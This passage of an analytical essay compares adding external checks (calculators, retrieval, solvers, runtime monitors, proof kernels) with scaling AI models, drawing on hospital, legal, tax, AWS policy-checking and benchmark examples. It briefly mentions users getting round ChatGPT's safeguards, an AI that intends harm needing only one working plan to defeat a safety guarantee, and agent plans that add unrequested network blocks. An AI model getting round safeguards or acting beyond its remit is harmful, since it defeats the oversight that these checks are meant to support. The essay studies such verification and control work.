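Copying errors disappeared because orders go directly into the electronic record, so nobody has to write them out again. Nurses still gave the medicine by hand, and scanning it first prevented fewer than half of the errors at that step. A scan can catch the wrong package, but a nurse may skip it, and it can't catch an order that was wrong from the start. Timing errors fell by 27%, but potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Software can remind a nurse that a dose is due, but the nurse may still not have time to give it.

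This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the improvement. They are very unlikely to explain why copying errors disappeared completely. A calculator that fetches a child's weight from the record also removes a step that a person or a model could get wrong.

### Legal citations and legal arguments

Looking up whether a cited case exists meets all five conditions, but it only prevents harm from invented cases. The commercial research tools often hallucinated in 2024 even though they were already searching collections of real cases.

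The quality of an argument fails the first condition because experienced lawyers disagree about what a good argument is. The court's decision doesn't settle it either, because it comes months after the filing and a judge may rule for one side on a point that its lawyers barely mentioned. Software can check that a brief is on time, within the length limit and accurate in its quotations, but a badly argued brief can pass all three checks.

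### Tax and benefits

Software handles rules made of numbers and conditions well. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park's entrance fee. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, and a $10 processing fee applies whenever there is a discount. Visitors can pay up to half the final fee with $1 credits, sold in fives for $3, but anyone who uses credits can get at most 25% off. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in low season, and a chatbot tells her she can't afford it.

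The obvious calculation supports the chatbot. The low-season fee is $37.50. Taking 40% off and adding the $10 fee gives $32.50, or $35.75 after tax, which is 35 cents too much.

But she can accept the smaller discount and use credits. The fee is then 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. She pays $15 of that with credits that cost her $9, and the remaining $23.125 in cash. She spends $32.125, or about $35.34 after tax, so she gets in with 6 cents to spare. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. A solver that searches every permitted combination finds the counterexample.

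Real tax law is longer but has much of the same structure. The programming language Catala is designed for turning statutes into code, and it handles general rules with exceptions, which are common in law. In 2020, Nils Holzenberger and colleagues wrote questions about invented taxpayers, based on sections of the US tax code. The language models of the time did poorly on them. The researchers also hand-coded the rules and facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, and built a program to solve all the questions.

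Somebody has to supply the facts the program uses, and that is often harder than applying the rules. A program can compute the tax of an employee or of a self-employed contractor, but deciding which one a delivery driver is may depend on how closely the company controls her work, and two inspectors can disagree about that. If the category is wrong, the program produces a precise but wrong figure, even though it applies that category's rules correctly. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) uses two benchmarks selected for this difference. In RuleArena, the situations fall into clear categories, while PolyGuard's policies depend more on concepts that someone has to interpret.

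An encoded rule can also be wrong, and more accurate arithmetic won't fix it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, was used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Dividing by 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each, including the ones in which she earned nothing, so she would wrongly appear to owe money. The scheme's arithmetic was correct, but the government later conceded that debts based on this averaging were unlawful, and it refunded or cancelled well over a billion Australian dollars.

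### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Encoding rules by hand is slow, so AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, sells a service that uses language models to do it. A customer uploads a policy, such as an airline's refund rules, and a model translates it into logic. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, several models separately translate the answer into the same logic. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the answer follows from the policy, and the service approves only answers that do.

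In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. It repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

The most detailed evidence comes from AWS too. An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 answers, using policy translations that no person had corrected. These are the results with three translating models that all had to agree:

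| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 |

The researchers report "soundness" of 99.4%, but they don't use the word in the sense that applies to a proof checker. They define it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved)/(all decisions)

which here is 1 − 10/1,689. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that this one approved, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%, and it held back 85% of the right answers. The share of all its decisions that were correct, which is what most people mean by accuracy, was 42.4%. If the advertised 99% is this kind of soundness, as seems likely, "accuracy" is a misleading word for it.

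An and colleagues measure how often any request ends in a wrong approval, which is useful to a company that handles thousands of chats a day and can send unapproved answers to a person. For a customer reading an approved answer, the more useful figure is the 5.6% of approved answers that were wrong. A third of the answers in the test were wrong to begin with, so approval made an error about six times less likely, which is less than the tenfold reduction that counts as one nine. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, so the result may not carry over to the mistakes that chatbots make on their own.

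The logic-based method also compares less well with a simpler one than the headline figure suggests. When three runs of a language model judged the same answers directly, without formal logic, 30 of the 396 answers they approved were wrong (7.6%). The difference from the logic-based method's 5.6% could easily be chance, and direct judging approved more than twice as many right answers.

*Position* (2026) argues that translating a problem into logic keeps the guarantee because a sound solver still makes the final decision, whereas even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to stay under a 1% limit. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statement. The AWS service also uses a sound solver, yet it let ten wrong answers through, presumably because a model had mistranslated the policy or the answer.

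In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how well a solver's verdict reveals such mistranslations. They compared 950 translations by language models with reference versions of the same problems. In 260 cases, the solver gave the same verdict for both versions, although they were not logically equivalent. For example, a translation might change "x > 5" to "x < 5". Both have solutions, so a solver that only reports whether a solution exists can't distinguish them. Some of the 260 translations may be reasonable readings of a vague problem, since the test counts any departure from the reference as a mismatch.

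The researchers then trained a language model to spot the mismatches without seeing the reference. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, the model ranks the faithful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the solver's result alone. It could help choose which translations a person should read, but it is itself a learned model and makes errors.

People can also correct the translation of a policy before the service uses it. An and colleagues did this with Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 and correct ones rose from 11 to 20. With only 20 approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The people correcting the translation had also run some of the test questions while they worked.

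Most of that effort seems to have gone into points the policy left unclear. Passengers may get a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether those who wait and then fly can claim it. Only the airline can decide that. The automatic translation had also missed exceptions. One rule refused a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another gave a refund to anyone the airline had denied boarding, so the service treated a passenger turned away at the gate as a contradiction. The check helped here by identifying the two rules that someone had to reconcile.

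*interwhen* (2026) automates more of the process by having a language model turn a written policy into a specification, then write a checking program in Lean with a proof that the program meets the specification. These checkers performed about as well as Python checkers that people had validated. The specification may still misstate the policy, which is a limitation of any such proof.

Nobody outside AWS seems to have published a test of its service. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a commentary on security in AI-written code, repeats the soundness figure from AWS's researchers without testing it.

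### Chips, cryptography and access rules

When chip designers rearrange a circuit to make it faster or smaller, the old circuit often serves as the specification for the new one, and a solver can check that the two give the same output for every input. For cryptographic code, a public standard defines the correct output for each input and key. Timing can still leak a key, but developers can also require, and check, that the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the key. In both fields, the check can finish before anyone manufactures the chip or releases the code. The bugs found in the unproved parts of lean-zip and CompCert show that the surrounding code needs checking too.

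Access rules are just as easy to apply but harder to get right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed logical rules to decide which tools an AI agent may use. The rules always give the same result for the same request, but in the paper's words, "determinism is not the same as correctness". A policy can allow something dangerous because nobody thought to forbid it. The paper recommends having other people write test scenarios and deliberately altering rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

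An action can also be permitted and still be a bad idea. In *SOCpilot* (2026), language models planned responses to security incidents, and fixed rules checked the plans. Every action was in the approved catalogue, but the plans differed from those in the analysts' records, mainly by adding recovery steps and blocks on outgoing traffic. Blocking traffic can be right during an attack, but in a hospital it might also cut the wards off from an outside laboratory. Checking a plan against a list of approved actions can't determine when the block is worth that harm.

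Product design involves more of this kind of judgement. Engineers can state how much weight a child's car seat must bear and test for it. They will find it much harder to specify a test for whether parents in a hurry will fit the seat correctly, and the most informative evidence comes after the seats go on sale.

### Limits on vehicles and aircraft

A runtime monitor is a small program that watches a system as it operates and overrides it if it breaks a limit. A car, for instance, should never go so fast that it can't stop within the clear road ahead. If v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate of braking, the distance it needs is

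d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 10 + 33.3 metres, or about 43, to stop. The monitor permits this speed if the road is clear for 50 metres but brakes if it is clear for only 40. It does so regardless of the driving model's output, so the limit holds equally well for a large model and a small one.

But the 50 metres come from the car's perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian 30 metres away, the monitor will calculate correctly and still permit a fatal speed. The braking rate is also an assumption, and if a wet road halves it, the car needs about 77 metres to stop.

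No one can check perception the way the monitor checks speed, because no one can write a rule that identifies exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian. Developers can measure error rates on images that people have labelled, but the images a car's camera takes on the road have no labels. Using several sensors helps, but like the kernels of proof checkers, they don't always fail independently. Heavy rain or an oddly shaped obstacle can confuse more than one at once.

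The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show that an automatic override that acts on a false reading can be more dangerous than none. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights, the one sensor the software relied on gave false readings, so the software pushed the nose down again and again.

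*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests that monitors in self-driving cars should also check whether the designers' assumptions still hold. If the designers assumed dry roads and good visibility, the car should detect fog and switch to a simpler backup system with stricter limits. This works well for a car, which can usually slow down and pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying while the problem is resolved.

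### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

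They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance, since OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while engineers with better theory have brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 60, or nearly two nines, using simplified models and safety margins, without describing every bolt and gust of wind.

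The proposal's own examples vary greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification is mostly that both versions behave alike, and the task comes close to meeting all five conditions. Another example is an AI that diagnoses disease. Its specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model is a model of the human body. Nobody knows how to write either in enough detail to prove anything useful about a patient.

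The main objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted in 1979 that people could write precise specifications even for large programs, and a world model also has to get the facts right. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to observe.

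One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

This is a sensible way to state a guarantee, but it requires ε to be very small. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. For a 99% chance that the guarantee holds for the hour, ε must be below about 3 in 10 million. Showing that ε is this small for a busy street means collecting evidence about the world, which brings back the limits of testing that the proof was supposed to avoid. The formula gives a lower limit, so the real chance could be much higher if most of the model's mistakes are harmless.

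They also reply that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to hold for everything the AI might do, while an AI that wants to do harm needs only one plan that works and can correct it as it goes. The proposal also requires a model that people can audit, and the AI's knowledge of the world could be in a neural network that nobody can read.

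Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write those assumptions down, where others can criticise them. That is a good reason to build such models, but the assumptions may still be false, and people may trust a result too much because it comes with a proof.

The proposal is strongest where the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues list projects such as computers that no one can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and machines that make DNA but provably can't make certain pathogens. A DNA machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences before making anything, and the check would take little computation. The proof would cover only the listed sequences, so biologists would have to keep adding new ones, including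 altered versions that are just as dangerous.

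## Adding checks compared with scaling the model

A hospital with a fixed budget can pay for a larger model or build checks around its current one. The better choice depends on which errors occur now, because a larger model may make every kind of error somewhat rarer, while a check can nearly eliminate one kind without reducing the others.

### An example with three error classes

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant fails on 10% of its tasks. Wrong arithmetic accounts for 4 percentage points, misremembered facts for 3, and poor judgement, such as choosing a calculation the patient doesn't need, for 3. The hospital adds a calculator with coverage of 0.98 and a residual error of 0.1%, and retrieval from its records with coverage of 0.90 and a residual error of 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that each failure has a single cause.

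The formula for one error class, (1 − c)·e + c·r, gives 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.18% for arithmetic and 0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.75% for recall.

| Error class | Unaided | With both checks | Share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4% | 0.18% | 5% |
| Recall | 3% | 0.75% | 19% |
| Judgement | 3% | 3% | 76% |
| Total | 10% | about 3.9% | 100% |

The total falls by a factor of about 2.55. To get the same cut from scaling alone, compute would have to grow by a factor of 2.55^(1/α), which depends heavily on the exponent:

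| Assumed exponent α | Compute to match these checks | Compute to match perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 11,000 times | about 170,000 times |
| 0.3 | about 23 times | about 55 times |
| 0.8 | about 3 times | about 4.5 times |

The first two exponents come from studies of loss, and nobody knows whether task failures follow them. The third is roughly what Sato's multiplication results imply for the Qwen2.5 models, if compute grows in step with parameters. Judgement may well improve more slowly than multiplication. Still, the claim that two cheap tools are worth 11,000 times the compute depends on choosing the exponent that favours the tools. At today's prices, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost $1.1 trillion at the first exponent and $2.3 billion at the second, which AI companies could afford.

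Even perfect tools, used every time, would leave the 3% of failures that comes from poor judgement, so they would cut total failures by a factor of 3.3, or about half a nine. If a share u of the failures belongs to classes that no check covers, checks can reduce the total by a factor of at most 1/u. Gaining one full nine requires u to be 10% or less, and here it is 30%. The same rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law, under which the part of a program that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can run.

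Checks and scaling also combine well. If a larger model cut every unaided error rate by a factor of 2.55 and the hospital kept both checks, the total error rate would fall to about 1.9%, half the rate with either the checks or the larger model alone.

### Costs that the example leaves out

The calculation leaves out the work that checks require. A calculator requires almost none, but someone has to write and correct the rules that other checks apply. This took several hours for Ryanair's refund policy, and the proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. The rules then need maintenance. A hospital has to update its drug list whenever regulators change a dose, whereas switching to a newer model often takes little more than changing settings and running a round of tests.

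Checks also take time. A database lookup adds a fraction of a second, but a proof that needs several attempts can add minutes. That delay is too long for controlling a car but hardly matters when designing a chip.

Abstentions also create work for staff. Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 1,000 tasks a day and its checks leave 2% of them blank. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to complete each blank task, that is more than three hours of work a day. The extra work is probably worthwhile for 61 fewer failures, but a small clinic with no pharmacist on duty may not be able to do it.

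A developer pays for training once but pays for an extra step at answer time on every query, so the number of queries matters. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports a comparison by Noam Brown of OpenAI. Brown suggested that instead of raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion, a developer could let the model reason for longer, raising the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15. The extra $0.14 per query adds up to the $9 billion saved after about 64 billion queries. A hospital will never make that many queries, but a service that answers a billion a day would reach that number in about nine weeks. Longer reasoning is not an external check, but the same calculation applies to any check with a noticeable cost per use.

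### The argument for compound systems

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for spending on the system around a model in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*. They define a compound system as one with several interacting parts, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or a code interpreter. They argue that in many applications such a system improves results more cheaply than scaling the model, and that developers can change its design much faster than they can train a new model.

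Their main example is a coding contest. Suppose that the best model solves 30% of the problems, and that tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that writes many programs and tests each one might reach 80% with the same model. These figures are hypothetical, and the assumed gain from scaling is so small that it decides the comparison in advance. If failures follow a power law in the training budget, a fall from 70% to 65% for three times the budget implies an exponent of about 0.07. At that rate, cutting failures from 70% to 20% would take around 100 million times the budget, so almost any system would look cheap in comparison.

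Google's Gemini model scored 83.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when it answered each question once after seeing five examples. It scored 90.0% when software called it 32 times per question and took the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. This cut wrong answers by a factor of about 1.6 without any external check. AlphaCode 2, another Google system, generated up to a million programs per problem, then filtered and scored them, and performed at the 85th percentile of human contestants. Generating that many programs takes a great deal of computation, so this is not a good example of clever design replacing compute.

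Some of Zaharia and colleagues' other reasons for using compound systems are stronger because they don't depend on how fast models improve. A hospital can restrict retrieval to the records a nurse is allowed to see, whereas a model trained on every patient's records can't reliably keep them apart. A retriever can also supply this morning's test result. But Zaharia and colleagues concede that compound systems are harder to debug and monitor, depend on the quality of the data fed to them, and can create security risks that a single model doesn't have. Developers also have to divide the response time among the parts, for example by deciding whether the search gets 20 or 80 milliseconds when an answer must arrive in 100.

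In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the much stronger claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work with such software. He points to Claude Code's leaked source code, in which one file of 3,167 lines consists largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He also counts code interpreters and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as neurosymbolic.

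The leaked file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary programming, but not how much that programming contributes to its success. Finding out would require changing the model and the software one at a time. Two results on verified programming come close to that test and suggest that both matter. A better procedure more than doubled GPT-5.4's score on the same Lean tasks, although part of that procedure was letting the model reason. With the tools unchanged, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of ten theorems, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved them all.

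Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes better evidence from a Tufts University study, in which Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz tested robot-control models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With three blocks, the best purely neural model succeeded 34% of the time and a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, so the hybrid failed about one-thirteenth as often. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models never finished. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

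This result is impressive, but the puzzle suits a planner perfectly. Its rules are short and exact, and computer scientists have known how to solve it for well over 50 years. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid is purpose-built and that the approach is "not a panacea". Building a general version is much harder. William Regli, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that combining neural and symbolic parts requires designing a "two-headed beast".

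### The argument for general methods

The classic objection to adding checks is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he argued that general methods that exploit computation win in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, then reached a plateau and even held back progress. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in speech recognition, computer vision and, 20 years after chess, Go. He added that time researchers spend on one approach leaves less for the other.

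If Sutton is right, the hospital should be wary of investing in elaborate rules that the next model will make unnecessary. But he objects specifically to building in "how we think we think", and the two methods he recommends are learning and search. His objection doesn't apply to a calculator, which doesn't encode a theory of how people think. A system that generates thousands of proofs and keeps the one that a kernel accepts is doing large-scale search, and it needs the kernel to determine when to stop.

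His argument applies much better to fixed workflows. In the circuit study by Sadia and colleagues, for example, the developers used their knowledge of how to do the job to fix the order of the model's steps in advance. A better model may learn to work without that fixed order, but it would still need SPICE to simulate the circuit.

Schiestle and Imbrie describe how models take over such work. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined them in a single network and beat the original by 100 games to none. Users had to ask models to reason step by step until OpenAI trained o1 to do so by default. In retrieval, OneGen merges the component that finds documents with the model that writes the answer.

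In each case the model learned a skill, but AlphaGo Zero still used the exact rules of Go, and OneGen still retrieves from external documents. Training can teach a model to search well, but it can't supply facts newer than the training data, such as what a child weighed this morning. Schiestle and Imbrie also accept that systems keep some advantages, including easier updates, tighter control and access to current sources.

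Absorption reduces the value of a check. Adding one to an error class removes c·(e − r), which shrinks as the unaided error e falls. Once a model gets only 0.1% of its sums wrong, a calculator that it mishandles 0.1% of the time does not reduce errors, and one it mishandles more often would add them.

### A reliability ceiling for each task

Some errors may be beyond any model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task as

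R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

Here X is the model's input and Y is the target answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer before anyone sees the input. One bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options. I(X;Y) is how much of H(Y) the input removes.

Suppose a doctor might write any of 16 equally likely prescriptions, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. The question leaves only four of them possible, so it supplies 2 bits and the ceiling is 2/4, or 0.5. The patient's record would rule out two more and raise the ceiling to 0.75. Good doctors disagree about which of the remaining two to prescribe, and no additional fact would settle that disagreement.

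Majumdar uses "resolvable gap" for the part that more information could close and "subjective gap" for the rest. In the example, each is 0.25. He proves that no model of any size can exceed the ceiling, because processing an input can't add information about the answer. He also proves that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap. He recommends that businesses automate tasks with no gap, supply context where the gap is resolvable, and leave the subjective part to a person.

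This advice is useful for retrieval, but the theorem doesn't explain why calculators help, although Majumdar includes them among the tools that raise the ceiling. The question fully determines the product of two numbers, so the ceiling for multiplication is already 1 and a calculator's output adds no information in his sense. It adds computation, which brings a model closer to the ceiling. Similarly, a difficult theorem and a trivial one can both have a ceiling of 1, so the ceiling doesn't show which one a model can prove.

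Readers can also easily mistake the ceiling for a success rate. In the prescription example, a model that has read the record has a ceiling of 0.75 but matches a particular doctor's choice only half the time. If either of the last two prescriptions would help the patient, the model can avoid harmful mistakes entirely. Majumdar similarly counts all programs that meet the specification as equivalent. Much of the subjective gap may disappear if people judge letters and treatment plans this way.

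Majumdar's results on long answers and on scaling need stronger assumptions. One is that later text never undoes an earlier error, although reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. Another result relies on an oracle that finds an error in a half-written answer and replaces it with something correct. A proof checker can only reject, so the model still has to find the repair. Majumdar derives the power law for loss by assuming that two properties of the training tasks also follow power laws. His formulas have three adjustable numbers to fit two measured exponents, so their match with the Chinchilla law is weak evidence for them.

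He acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly and that his theory includes no costs. As indirect evidence, he compares public benchmarks and finds that top scores in mathematics tend to level off near 100%, while those in writing level off well below it. That fits his theory, but a writing test with unreliable graders would produce the same pattern.

### The same model with and without tools

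If models learn to do what tools do, the benefit of tools should shrink from one generation to the next. Humanity's Last Exam is a convenient test of this because developers often report scores with and without tools, which usually include web search and code execution. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors (2026) describe the exam's 2,500 questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

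The figures below for xAI's Grok 4 come from Scientific American. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, and those for DeepSeek's model come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Points gained | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
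| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (2026) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

Tools raised Grok 4's score by 13 points and Mythos Preview's by 8, but they removed the same share of each model's wrong answers. Mythos Preview gained fewer points because it had fewer wrong answers to remove. DeepSeek's model gained more from tools, both in points and in the share of wrong answers removed. These results give little evidence that tools are becoming redundant.

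The same figures also show how much models improved without tools. Mythos Preview without tools easily beat Grok 4 with them. Wrong answers fell by a factor of 1.7 from Grok 4 to Mythos Preview, both with and without tools, so the gains from tools and from the better model roughly multiplied. However, three models from three companies can't establish a trend, and the companies ran the tests themselves with different tools. A model with web search may also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources of the answers and marked an answer wrong if a review confirmed that it came from one.

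Scores with tools have since stalled. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 64.7% for Mythos Preview in April and 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 65.0% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The plateau may be due to Majumdar's ceiling, faulty answer keys, or questions that no search can help with.

The comparison is harder to interpret in competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects to reporting scores from models that used Python on AIME and HMMT, two American contests, because contestants are supposed to work by hand. A program can try every case in a problem meant to test whether someone could find a shortcut.

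Python has become much less necessary for exam mathematics. In the 2025 tests by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, a code interpreter still added 5.5 points to the average score on competition problems. In November 2026, reporters gave Claude Opus 5.5 the new South Korean university entrance exam, and it got all 46 mathematics questions right, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026). By its own account, it solved most without code and used Python to check two questions about probability. If that account is accurate, there was very little for the interpreter to correct. However, this was an informal test of material easier than competition problems, and a perfect score on 46 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

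Scores on harder mathematics are also rising. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not give separate scores with and without tools.

The errors that remain are often ones no tool covers. Perplexity's free service left two questions on the Korean exam unanswered because it couldn't read a chart and a graph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on four related prompts. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

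Judgement about what the user wants may also be improving slowly. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for. This is one blogger's assessment, backed by the mostly negative reactions he collected, and another model may do better. But failures of this kind would dominate in the example, and a calculator would not prevent them.

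### What the proofs of 2026 add to the argument

Advocates of adding checks and advocates of scaling the model can both cite the machine-checked proofs of 2026. Lean and the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis were available to everyone before Alpöge and Claude began work, and a kernel would have checked a proof from any model by the same rules. But a proof that passed still required a model and a mathematician able to produce it.

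Gaps between prime numbers are a smaller example. For over a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. A proof checker could have verified a proof of the 186 bound years ago, if anyone had written one.

Without the kernel to check them, 17 million lines of proof from an author who didn't fully understand them would have convinced almost nobody. The kernel removed the doubt about validity, but a weak model using the same kernel would have produced one rejected proof after another.

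A less capable model can handle easier proofs. In the work by Serbanuta and colleagues, the cheap GPT-6 Luna proved most of the theorems about programs, leaving only the rest for Claude Opus 5.5. A reliable check makes this arrangement safe because it exposes every failure of the cheap model. Developers also train models on answers that a program has verified, so part of the apparent progress from scale depends on checks built earlier.

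### Where to spend the next unit of effort

The better choice is the one that avoids more harm per dollar. For a given class, let h be the harm from one failure, e the unaided error, c the coverage and r the residual error.

- A new check avoids h·c·(e − r), minus the harm from any abstentions it causes.
- Raising the coverage of an existing check by Δc avoids h·Δc·(e − r).
- A better model that multiplies unaided error rates by m, where m is less than 1, avoids h·(1 − m)·(1 − c)·e in every class, with c = 0 where there is no check. It may also reduce r by handling its tools better.

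In the example, once both checks are in place, a perfect calculator would cut the failure rate by at most 0.18 percentage points. Raising retrieval coverage from 0.90 to 0.99 would cut it by 0.23 points. Doubling the model's compute would also cut it by about 0.23 points if the exponent is 0.1, but by 0.63 points if it is 0.3. Extending retrieval is clearly the better choice for the hospital at the lower exponent, since connecting one more database costs far less than doubling a model. If the exponent is 0.3, a new model at the same price could be the better buy.

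These calculations treat all failures as equally harmful. If a misremembered fact did five times the harm of a poor judgement, the remaining recall errors would count for 3.75, compared with 3 for judgement errors, and retrieval would take priority even though judgement causes four times as many failures.

To apply the rule, a developer should collect a sample of real failures, sort them by cause and weight them by harm. If the most harmful class meets the conditions for an external check but has none, the developer should fund one next. If it already has a check, the developer should find out whether more of the failures come from cases that skipped the check or from wrong inputs to it, and fix the larger source. If no check can cover the class, the developer should spend the money on supplying missing context, a better model or a person to review those decisions.
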